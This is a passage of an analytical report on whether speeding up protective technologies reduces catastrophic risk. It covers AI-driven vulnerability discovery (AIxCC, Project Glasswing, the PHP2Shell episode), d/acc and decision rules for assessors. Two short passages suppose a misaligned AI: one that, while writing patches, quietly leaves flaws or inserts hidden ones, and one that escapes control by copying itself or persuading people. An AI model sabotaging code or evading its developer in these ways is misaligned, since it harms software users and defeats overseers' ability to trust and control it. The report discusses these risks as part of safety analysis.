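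They don't expect the same pattern everywhere. They argue that missile defence, for example, is unlikely to meet the conditions for it, so a good result in software is weak evidence of whether a larger missile shield would help.

### When repairs are slow

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Let r be the share of the defender's discoveries that it fixes before an attacker can use them. The attacker then has 100f(1 − rf) flaws left. The table gives this number for some invented values.

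| Share of discoveries fixed in time | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

In the last row, better tools for finding flaws keep helping attackers, however good the tools become. This happens whenever r is one half or less, because the attacker's total peaks when f reaches 1/(2r), which is then at least 100 percent. Finding the same flaws as the attacker doesn't help much if the defender leaves most of them unrepaired.

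Defenders can partly make up for slow repairs by having several layers of protection, so that one flaw isn't enough to let an attacker in. But speed matters there too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an intruder has to get past ten barriers and has an even chance of passing each one before somebody notices. It succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If AI raises the chance at each barrier to 60 percent, it succeeds about once in 165, and the defender needs four more barriers to restore the original odds. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds a similar sensitivity in a more detailed model. It also notes that defenders can slow things down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and that attackers often have to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

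### What AI has found

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real software. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA reports this as 86 percent found and 68 percent patched, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. Those percentages match a total of 63, the number of challenges, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which gives 77 and 61 percent.

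The average patch took 45 minutes, and a successful task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which are probably a better guide to how they would perform on ordinary software. They produced 11 patches for real flaws, all for Java programs and none for C programs. The finalists then competed for bonus prizes by searching important open-source software, and had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

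A month later, AI was helping to find far more flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could repair important software before attackers found its flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

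Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May 2026 it had the following results.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some flaws without checking them first because maintainers had asked it to. Nine out of ten of the flaws people checked were real, so false alarms were not the main problem. But maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. If that share never improved, the attacker in the earlier example would be left with about 10 flaws when each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, and 79 when each finds 90 percent.

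It probably did improve. Anthropic was still early in the 90 days it gives maintainers before publishing a flaw, and it may not have counted every patch. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's competition. Writing a patch is evidently quicker than checking that it works and doesn't break anything else, which in open-source projects is often done by a volunteer. Companies that could change their own code without asking anyone patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model that was already on sale.

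### The PHP emergency

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its developers issued emergency repairs for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server. They had noticed the first signs two years earlier, while fixing something else. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody could find a way to exploit the problem at the time, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. The Foundation, which funds much of the work on PHP, calls the delay "a structural failure".

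On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought AI might produce this kind of overlap, although we can't judge how common it is from one coincidence. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), Calif had been working with an OpenAI model, so the two discoveries may be less independent than they look.

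The repairs took another ten weeks and changed about 200 files. Meanwhile, the developers quietly coordinated with the largest web hosting companies. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration. PHP released the repairs the next day.

Attackers had already started trying to exploit the flaws, and Amazon saw attempts from 17 October, according to Greig (2026) in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws independently, the defenders' search came just in time, but if they stole the details, the search itself created some of the danger, as a search for pandemic viruses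 might.

So far the damage seems small. By 22 October there had been millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attacks in the first five days, but saw no mass exploitation. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had confirmed two successful attacks, both against computers the company had deliberately left vulnerable. Whittaker thinks the secret was mostly kept, and that defenders were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

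On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle the question, because the precautions may have prevented some. But the precautions were also disruptive, as Japanese banks went offline and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

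Hurried patches can also cause outages. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press (2026) describes a series of outages in mid-November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Only the agency's outage has an official link to hurried patching, and one case is too few to estimate how often such patching causes outages.

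### Why a repair can expose the people who don't install it

Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was. In an invented example, a million servers share a flaw, and there is a 2 percent chance that attackers already know about it. The expected number of exposed servers is therefore 20,000. If every attacker learns of the flaw when the developers publish a repair, every server that hasn't installed the repair is exposed. Publication then reduces the expected number of exposed servers only after more than 98 percent of servers have installed the repair.

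If AI raises the chance that attackers already know about a flaw to 50 percent, publishing it helps as soon as half the servers have updated. The case for publishing quickly therefore gets stronger as attackers' tools improve. But the people who update last are worse off either way, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP in October.

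In theory, more investment on both sides may eventually favour defenders, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this depends on defenders actually investing. An attacker who improves while the target does nothing will gain an advantage, and many organisations are slow to adopt new defences.

### Giving defenders the stronger model first

Project Glasswing tries to avoid the dangerous middle of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve by letting defenders improve first. In the earlier example, the attacker kept 9, then 25, then 9 flaws as both sides went from finding 10 percent to 50 and then 90 percent. If the defender instead stays one step ahead, the attacker keeps 5 flaws when the defender finds 50 percent and the attacker 10, and 5 again when the defender finds 90 percent and the attacker 50. The total rises to 9 once the attacker also finds 90 percent, which is still well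 below 25.

The benefit almost disappears if repairs are slow. If defenders fix only 14 percent of what they find, being a step ahead reduces the attacker's total in the middle stage from 46.5 flaws to 43.7.

How long the lead lasts is uncertain. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. The PHP case suggests the lead may have been shorter in practice. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but it made repairing this flaw its top priority only in August, four months after Glasswing began, once people using another company's model had shown how serious the flaw was. The case doesn't compare the two models directly, though, and the people who found the flaw were also defenders.

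Six months may be enough time to write most of the patches. Anthropic expected its open-source search to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws in about 1,000 projects, an average of about four per project. At two weeks per flaw, maintainers could fix four in eight weeks, even working on one at a time. Some projects will have more than four, and getting everyone to install the patches will take longer.

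In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so the first 200 were at most about one in 1,000. It chose them because an attack on their software could do enormous damage, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. That is sensible, and a hospital that isn't a partner still benefits when its software supplier is. But it doesn't help with software the hospital wrote itself or programs whose makers no longer update them.

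Money is another limit. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The free use mainly helps people find more flaws, but many projects are short of people to fix them. For example, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 real flaws but also had to deal with over 100 reports that were mistaken, repeated earlier ones or described problems nobody could reproduce.

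Staged access also concentrates power in whoever grants it. Anthropic decides which organisations get to protect themselves first, and a government can overrule it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A foreign bank that relied on one of them would have lost access to it for almost three weeks.

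The list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous, because it could be stolen. In May, Anthropic knew of about 1,280 serious flaws in open-source software that it had either not yet reported or not yet seen patched. Anyone who stole that list could exploit the flaws without having to find them. Each flaw becomes less useful to an attacker as people install the patch, so such a list becomes less dangerous if repairs keep up with discoveries.

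### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to apply the same approach much more widely. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up protective technologies, especially ones that don't give a central authority more power. His examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and tools for checking whether information is true. He offers d/acc as an alternative both to speeding up all technology and to putting a few trusted institutions in charge of it.

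Buterin's d/acc is close to differential technology development, but he cares more about who ends up in control. A surveillance system that caught every terrorist might pass a test based only on catastrophes, but under d/acc, the power it gives the police would count against it.

The approach relies on identifying defensive technologies, but critics object that technologies aren't inherently offensive or defensive. A missile shield, for example, can provoke a rival into building more weapons. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that "offense-defense balance" has several meanings, such as how much damage attacks do and how willing people are to attack. It suggests spending less time working out which side the balance favours and more time shifting it towards defence.

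Software is relatively easy to defend because a program has a limited number of flaws, and if they are all fixed, an attacker has nothing to exploit. Biology seems much harder. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even an excellent model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one. Cleaning the air would help because it doesn't depend on outperforming the attacker's model.

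Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) deals more directly with the possibility that powerful AI arrives within a few years. He no longer thought that speeding up good technologies would be enough if that happened. He suggested making developers, companies and users legally liable for the harm AI does. If liability proved too weak, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Under this plan, large AI machines would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies. Because the bodies could only stop all the machines at once, and not just one country's, the system would be less useful for attacking a rival than one that could turn off selected chips. But any of the three could still make demands of everyone by refusing to sign.

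### Tools for forecasting and coordination

AI could also help people make better decisions about dangers they already know of. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought describe three groups of useful applications. The first would help people understand what is coming, for example by forecasting a policy's effects. The second would help them cooperate, by assisting negotiators or checking whether each side keeps its promises. The third would address particular dangers, for instance by automating research on AI safety or defences against disease.

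Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that general progress in AI would eventually produce many of these tools anyway, but they want to change the order in which the tools and the dangers arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to design dangerous viruses is due in 24 months and a tool for detecting such viruses in 26. Speeding up the tool by three months would close the gap. If the tool were due in 48 months, the same speed-up would close only an eighth of the gap. Small speed-ups therefore matter most when the protective tool and the danger are due at about the same time, which is hard to know in advance.

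They suggest collecting the right data, building software around existing models, and giving useful applications more computing power. Much of this can make a tool better without improving the underlying model. For example, a collection of past forecasts and their outcomes would help train a forecasting system but do little to speed up AI in general. Software that lets a model work on a problem for weeks would be more worrying, since AI developers could use it for almost anything.

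Forecasting and coordination tools can also serve people with bad intentions. A government could use better forecasts to choose the best moment to attack, and a group planning a coup could use coordination tools to organize it. Both kinds of tool also depend on people having good reasons to trust them. If two governments relied on the same wrong forecast, they could both make the same mistake. These tools are likely to be most valuable when both sides already want to avoid a disaster but can't agree on the facts or the terms, as with tools for verifying a treaty.

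### Does defence feed the race?

The models best at finding flaws so far have been general-purpose ones from the companies racing to build more powerful AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up offensive capabilities. Every bank that buys AI to protect itself also gives the developer more money for the next model, and demand for protection grows as the models become more dangerous.

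How serious this danger is depends on what the defensive project adds. Using an existing model to repair more software speeds up AI development very little. Training a more powerful model for defenders speeds it up much more and also makes future attackers stronger. Much of a model's skill at finding flaws also seems to come from its programming ability, which developers would want anyway. A grant to pay software maintainers would therefore carry much less of this danger than a grant to build a better model for finding flaws, and at present it might also do more good.

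The other objection is that better computer security might do little to prevent loss of control over AI. An AI may not need to break in anywhere, because it already has access to its developer's computers. It might also get what it wants by persuading people. Secure software would help mainly if the AI had to get into other systems, for example to copy itself beyond the developer's reach. Secure software would also make a powerful model harder for criminals to steal.

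Even a small effect could be worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that loss of control makes up 8 percentage points of existential risk, and a quarter of that comes from situations where the AI has to break into other people's computers. If better security prevented one in ten of those catastrophes, it would remove 0.2 points of risk. At the rate used in earlier examples, bringing dangerous AI forward by a month would add about 0.02 points, so the project could speed up dangerous AI somewhat and still reduce risk on net. If security prevented only one in a hundred, a one-month speedup would roughly cancel the benefit.

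This assumes that the AI doing the repairs is trustworthy. If AI writes most of the world's patches, a model with goals of its own could leave some flaws in place or add hidden new ones. Developers could have a different company's model check each patch, though similar models may miss the same flaws. PHP's security team still has a person work on every patch and make every decision. That is a reasonable safeguard against an untrustworthy model, but it is one of the reasons repairs take so long.

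## The criteria that the cases support, and how far to trust a verdict

Few of the eight cases have a single answer. Using AI to find software flaws reduces risk if somebody repairs them, but paying for a stronger model to find more flaws might not. The table therefore gives separate verdicts where parts of a case differ, and nuclear locks and missile defence have separate rows. The confidence in brackets refers to the direction of the effect, not its size.

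| Case | Target risk | Baseline | Misuse and accidents | If work stops halfway | Spillover | Strategic response | Who gains power | Verdict (confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid deflector, built early | Large impacts | Build one after finding a threat | Someone steers or nudges an asteroid into Earth | A weak push moves the impact elsewhere | Little | Rivals may want their own | Its owner | Adds a little risk (moderate) |
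| Search for pandemic viruses | Natural pandemics | Others need years to find the same viruses | Thousands of people could make a listed virus | One published genome is enough for an attacker | Helps people engineer viruses | Little known | Lone attackers | Adds risk (moderate) |
| Nuclear locks | Unauthorised launches | Guards, or separate storage of warheads | Little | Leaders trust locks that crews leave open | Little | Owners may put more weapons on alert | Holders of the codes | Reduce risk for weapons already on alert (fairly high) |
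| Missile defence | Small or accidental attacks | Deterrence without a large shield | Cover for a first strike | Rivals keep their extra warheads | Little | More warheads, faster launches | The country with the shield | Could go either way (low) |
| Alignment research such as RLHF | Step risk from AI | Companies develop it later | Serves any owner's goals | A better product without safer AI | AI comes days to months sooner | Competitors join the race | Leading AI companies | Varies by method; RLHF unclear (low) |
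| Whole brain emulation | Step risk from AI | AI arrives first | Stolen copies, or armies of loyal ones | Discoveries help AI developers | Possibly large | Hard to predict | Owners of the computers | A large programme probably adds risk (low) |
| Secure AI chips | Unsafe training runs | Export controls without checks in the chips | Surveillance, remote shutdown | Older chips escape the rules | Freer trade speeds up AI | Buyers turn to other chips | Whoever sets the rules | Location checks change little (moderate); blocking chips unclear (low) |
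| Verification tools | Failed or broken agreements | Satellites, spies and promises | Spying | False assurance, or a modest agreement | Little | Cheaters hide work elsewhere | Inspecting governments | Research probably reduces risk slightly (moderate) |
| Defensive AI | Cyberattacks, theft of AI models | Attackers search with similar models | Attackers exploit the flaws | Known flaws without repairs | Sales fund stronger models | Attackers study the repairs | Whoever grants access | Repairs reduce risk (moderate); stronger models unclear (low) |

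### Start by dividing the technology

In several of these cases, people could get much of the protection without the riskiest step. Astronomers can search for asteroids without building a deflector, health workers can monitor people who handle wild animals without ranking viruses, and neuroscientists can map the hypothalamus without mapping the cortex. An assessor should ask for a version of the project that omits the riskiest step, and for an estimate of how much less protection that version would provide.

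RLHF is hard to divide into a protective part and a dangerous part, because the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions also makes it worth selling. When an assessor can't separate the two, they have to judge the technology as a whole.

### Four ways to reverse a verdict

A technology can work as its inventors hoped and still add risk through misuse, spillover, the responses of rivals and users, or concentration of power. Any one of these can outweigh the protection the technology provides.

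The risk of misuse decides the verdict on virus hunting, because thousands of people could use a published genome and one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The asteroid case shows that the possibility of misuse doesn't always settle the verdict, because the few people capable of it would have easier ways to kill. An assessor should find out how many people could misuse the technology, what else they would need, and what harm they could do without it.

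Spillover matters most when it helps a technology more dangerous than the one people want protection from. Emulation research could do this if it taught AI developers how brains learn. Alignment research is a less clear example, since in Gan's model spillover cancels only a small part of the benefit. It is useful to test capability alongside safety, and to find out whether companies building the dangerous technology want the results. Somebody outside the project should estimate how much sooner that technology would arrive because of the spillover.

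Missile defence is the best example of a technology that provokes a harmful response, and locks that encourage a government to put its missiles on alert are another. But responses are hard to trace, as the dispute over Russia's and China's reactions to the end of the ABM Treaty shows. What rivals build and how they train are better evidence than what they say, though an assessor should also ask what a cautious planner on the other side would have to assume.

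Concentration of power could reverse the verdict on chips that block forbidden work, even if the chance of a permanent tyranny is small. The virus case is a reason not to automatically favour whatever spreads power more widely. The assessor should ask who can change the rules, whether anyone can overrule those people, and whether the losers could ever recover their position.

### What only changes the size

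Four other things change the size of the effect but can't make a harmless technology harmful. They are the size of the target risk, the baseline, the chance of finishing the project, and how widely people use the result. They can still tip the balance when there is some harm to set against the protection. Measured against the baseline, the net reduction in risk is

q × (uB − M) − S

Here q is the chance that the project succeeds, B is the risk it would avert if everyone used it properly, and u is the share of that protection people get in practice. M is the harm done by the finished technology, and S is the harm that comes even if the project fails. If M and S are zero, a low q or u can only shrink the benefit towards zero.

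In the invented vaccine example, B was 0.8 percentage points, M was 0.5 and S was about 0.1. The project would break even with about a 35 percent chance of success if people got all the protection. If they get 90 percent of it, the project needs a 48 percent chance. If they get only 75 percent of it, even certain success isn't enough to break even.

The size of the target risk matters most in the asteroid case, where the survey cut that risk by a factor of about 20. For verification tools, it matters little unless governments want an agreement. An assessor should ask for estimates of the target risk and the largest risk the project might worsen, preferably from people who specialise in neither.

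The baseline also matters a great deal for asteroids, where waiting does little harm. The baseline for viruses is much less certain. The evidence to ask for is a list of who else is doing the work and how far behind they are.

The chance of finishing matters for emulation and missile shields because an unfinished project may cause harm without protecting anyone. It matters less for software, where each repair works without the others. A project's planners should be able to show what would exist if the money ran out after a third of the budget was spent.

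The Minuteman codes and the unrepaired software flaws suggest that an assessor should ask for records of how people use a technology rather than tests of what it can do. Cleaner air depends less on what users do, though someone must still install the equipment.

### An order for the questions

It makes sense to begin with questions that are cheap to answer and might end the inquiry.

1. Divide the technology, and find the least dangerous version that still protects people.
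2. Estimate the target risk and the baseline. If waiting would give nearly the same protection, wait.
3. List what the work will release before it protects anyone, and which dangerous technologies that would help. Settle this before the work starts, because nobody can recall a published discovery.
4. Count the people who could misuse the finished technology.
5. Ask how rivals and users would respond, including to a version that doesn't work.
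6. Ask who would gain power, and whether they could keep it permanently.
7. Estimate the chances of success and of wide use, and do the sum.

The last step comes after the others because engineers are often optimistic about both chances, and a large expected benefit can make the earlier questions seem unimportant. An emergency may require a different order. Once attackers were trying to exploit the flaws in PHP, the most urgent question was how quickly people could install the fixes.

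### Comparison with earlier rules

In *Differential technology development*, Sandberg lists conditions under which speeding up a protective technology is likely to work. The technology's effects should be mostly direct, more than one person should be able to evaluate it, and research policy should be able to speed it up. It should spread easily to wherever people need it, and its developers should be able to make it safe. Sandberg thinks a lack of glamour is often a good sign. He expects the approach to fail in zero-sum situations, where one side can gain only at another's expense.

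Most of Sandberg's summary fits the cases. Ventilation is unglamorous and acts directly on the problem, while rivals can see every gain in missile defence as a loss of their own ability to retaliate. But a virus genome also spreads easily, so ease of spreading is an advantage only if serious misuse is unlikely. The cases therefore suggest checking a technology's own safety early, though the summary puts it last. The summary also has no condition about who gains power.

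In *Nature* in 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for technological fixes, which Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes. The technology should largely contain the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution, people should be able to judge its results by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccines satisfy all three rules and work well even in a badly run health system. No method of teaching children to read is as reliable, because success depends on much more than the method.

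An asteroid deflector also does well on these rules. Pushing an asteroid acts directly on the problem, astronomers can measure the result, and the DART mission gave engineers something to improve. Yet building a deflector early probably adds risk. The rules help predict whether a fix will work, but they don't cover misuse or a rival's response. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose using the rules to screen technologies as one part of a wider selection process, which seems the right use for them.

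Failing the rules isn't a reason to reject a project either. Verification tools fail the first rule, since sensors can't make governments want an agreement, but research on them may still be worthwhile. Sarewitz says supporters of projects that fail the rules should describe them as exploration that has a significant chance of failure and could succeed only in the long term. Emulation research could fairly be described that way.

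### How assessors go wrong

Hiram Maxim and the Soviet censors made different mistakes. The censors overlooked a use for Ufimtsev's work on radar, and a better list of questions might have helped them. Maxim had considered how people would respond to the machine gun, but he predicted their response incorrectly.

Experts can also be wrong about the physics. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because a form of lithium that they thought would be inert added to the blast. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation.

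Other surprises come from looking for harm in the wrong place. As Nielsen points out, refrigerators became safer when CFCs replaced ammonia. But CFCs also damaged the ozone layer, and an assessor who considered only the risks to the refrigerator's owner would have missed that.

Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Anyone can see that an experiment designed to make a virus more contagious might be dangerous. By this standard, verdicts on gain-of-function experiments deserve more trust than verdicts on brain emulation.

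The Collingridge dilemma is that people have the most influence over a technology early on, when they know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is hard to change. Researchers could have kept RLHF to themselves in 2017, but hardly anyone could have foreseen ChatGPT. By 2023 the effects of RLHF were much clearer, but every AI company knew about it.

Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different backgrounds, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. Reassessment is useful only if somebody can still change course, so a funder could pay in stages and decide in advance what result would end the project. This would work for a missile shield, although rivals might already have responded by the time the project ended. Ending a project after it had published a genome wouldn't undo the publication.

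The people who know a technology best often have a stake in it. Christiano was judging his own work on RLHF, Fouchier was judging his own laboratory, and Anthropic sells the kind of model it says defenders need. A second opinion is therefore valuable if it is independent, although insiders may be right and outsiders can be biased too. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposed projects reduce risk and each assessor judges correctly 80 percent of the time. If two assessors independently approve a project, the chance that it reduces risk is 94 percent. If the second assessor just trusts the first, the chance is still 80 percent.

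### When one approval is enough

Independent assessors can make matters worse if any one of them can start a project alone, because of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens even if everyone means well and nobody is biased. If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves is

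1 − (1 − p)^N

For the ten foundations in the earlier example, each with a 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one would err was about 65 percent. With 20 foundations, it would be 88 percent. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to think that a few would do little harm. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

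Sandberg points out that the same logic helps good projects. If each of ten funders had a 90 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, at least one would still support it 65 percent of the time. A rule against acting alone would therefore stop some good projects as well as bad ones. The table shows what happens if a project needs several approvals from ten independent assessors, each of whom approves a harmful project 10 percent of the time and a good one 50 percent of the time. (The 50 percent is also invented.)

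| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 | 7% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 38% |

Requiring three approvals stops most of the harmful projects and few of the good ones. A majority vote would stop more of the harmful projects but would also block most of the good ones here. The best number depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful project than to lose a good one. It makes sense to require more approvals for a decision nobody can reverse, such as publishing a dangerous genome, than for a grant the funder can stop paying.

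Assessors sometimes can't consult each other, perhaps because describing the project would reveal something dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should imagine being the most optimistic of the group, with everyone else opposed, and ask whether the project still looks worthwhile. In one version of their model, a project's true value and the assessors' errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A sole assessor should approve any project with an estimated value above zero, but each of four assessors should require an estimate of about 1.

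The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a project. If a good treaty needs ten governments to ratify it, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty will fail about 65 percent of the time. Rules for secure chips could have the same problem if every approver had a veto.

History gives some reason to doubt the case for conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a good deal of progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential. For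 existential risk, another reply is that humanity's history can't include a unilateral decision that ended it.

### Objections to the whole method

Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn in *Democratising Risk* that efforts to reduce existential risk can themselves cause harm, which they call response risk. Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they later keep, and the threat of extinction would justify almost anything. In the United States, the danger of nuclear war helped justify letting the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity.

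An assessor can count these harms under the questions about strategic responses or concentration of power. Response risk is therefore a reason to take those two questions seriously rather than abandon the method.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which technologies will be dangerous, and ask why speeding up some and slowing down others should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. But banning a dangerous technology in advance requires the same prediction. Whether to choose a ban or a defence also depends on the case, since bans tend to fail against technologies that are cheap and easy to hide.

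Cremer and Kemp's objection to numerical estimates is harder to answer. A probability can look scientific when it is only a guess, and it can hide the author's values. Break-even figures make the guess easier, because an assessor has to judge only whether misuse is more or less likely than a certain level, but they can still hide values. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk counts a permanent end to technological progress as a catastrophe, even if people live sustainably and fairly for another billion years. Anyone who accepts that definition will see more danger in a ban than someone who worries only about extinction.

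An assessor should therefore report the effect on extinction separately from the effect on humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies for reducing risk. Such an assembly could decide how much risk of tyranny to accept for a lower chance of extinction without needing to know how to make a dangerous virus.

Nielsen questions whether "defensive" is a clear enough category to be useful. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and strike back might count as defensive or offensive, depending on the government's policy and on how easily it could use them to strike first. In 2026 he goes further and argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world is dual use. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. But with some extra training, other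 people could probably make it work for those viruses too. Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches safe. Societies control fire mainly by changing what surrounds it, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014.

This is a good reason to distrust verdicts on basic knowledge. But applications can be much more one-sided than the knowledge behind them. Understanding how viruses spread might help someone design a worse one, but an air filter based on that understanding can't do much harm. Nielsen's preference for fireproof buildings over safe matches is itself a judgment about which protection works better on balance.

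The argument from cluelessness is an objection to every verdict, even one about air filters. Greaves observes in *Cluelessness* that even trivial acts have enormous consequences. Helping someone across a road delays other people by a few seconds, and this can change which children they conceive and everything those children later do. These effects don't fade with time, and they would cancel out only by a remarkable coincidence. So nobody can know whether helping will turn out for the best. But there is no more reason to expect good effects of this kind than bad ones, so they don't change the expected value of helping.

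That reply doesn't work when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Missile defence is an example. Assuming even odds doesn't solve the problem, because the answer can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In the earlier example of location checks on chips, three steps with even chances gave a one in eight chance of success. Dividing the same plan into six steps, each with even chances, would give one in 64. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

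The best reply is that cluelessness affects inaction too, so it doesn't favour leaving things alone. It is also worse for some technologies than for others. An air filter has fewer important side effects than a missile shield, and it is easier to tell whether they raise or lower risk. Someone who can't weigh the arguments about the shield can still spend the money on air filters.
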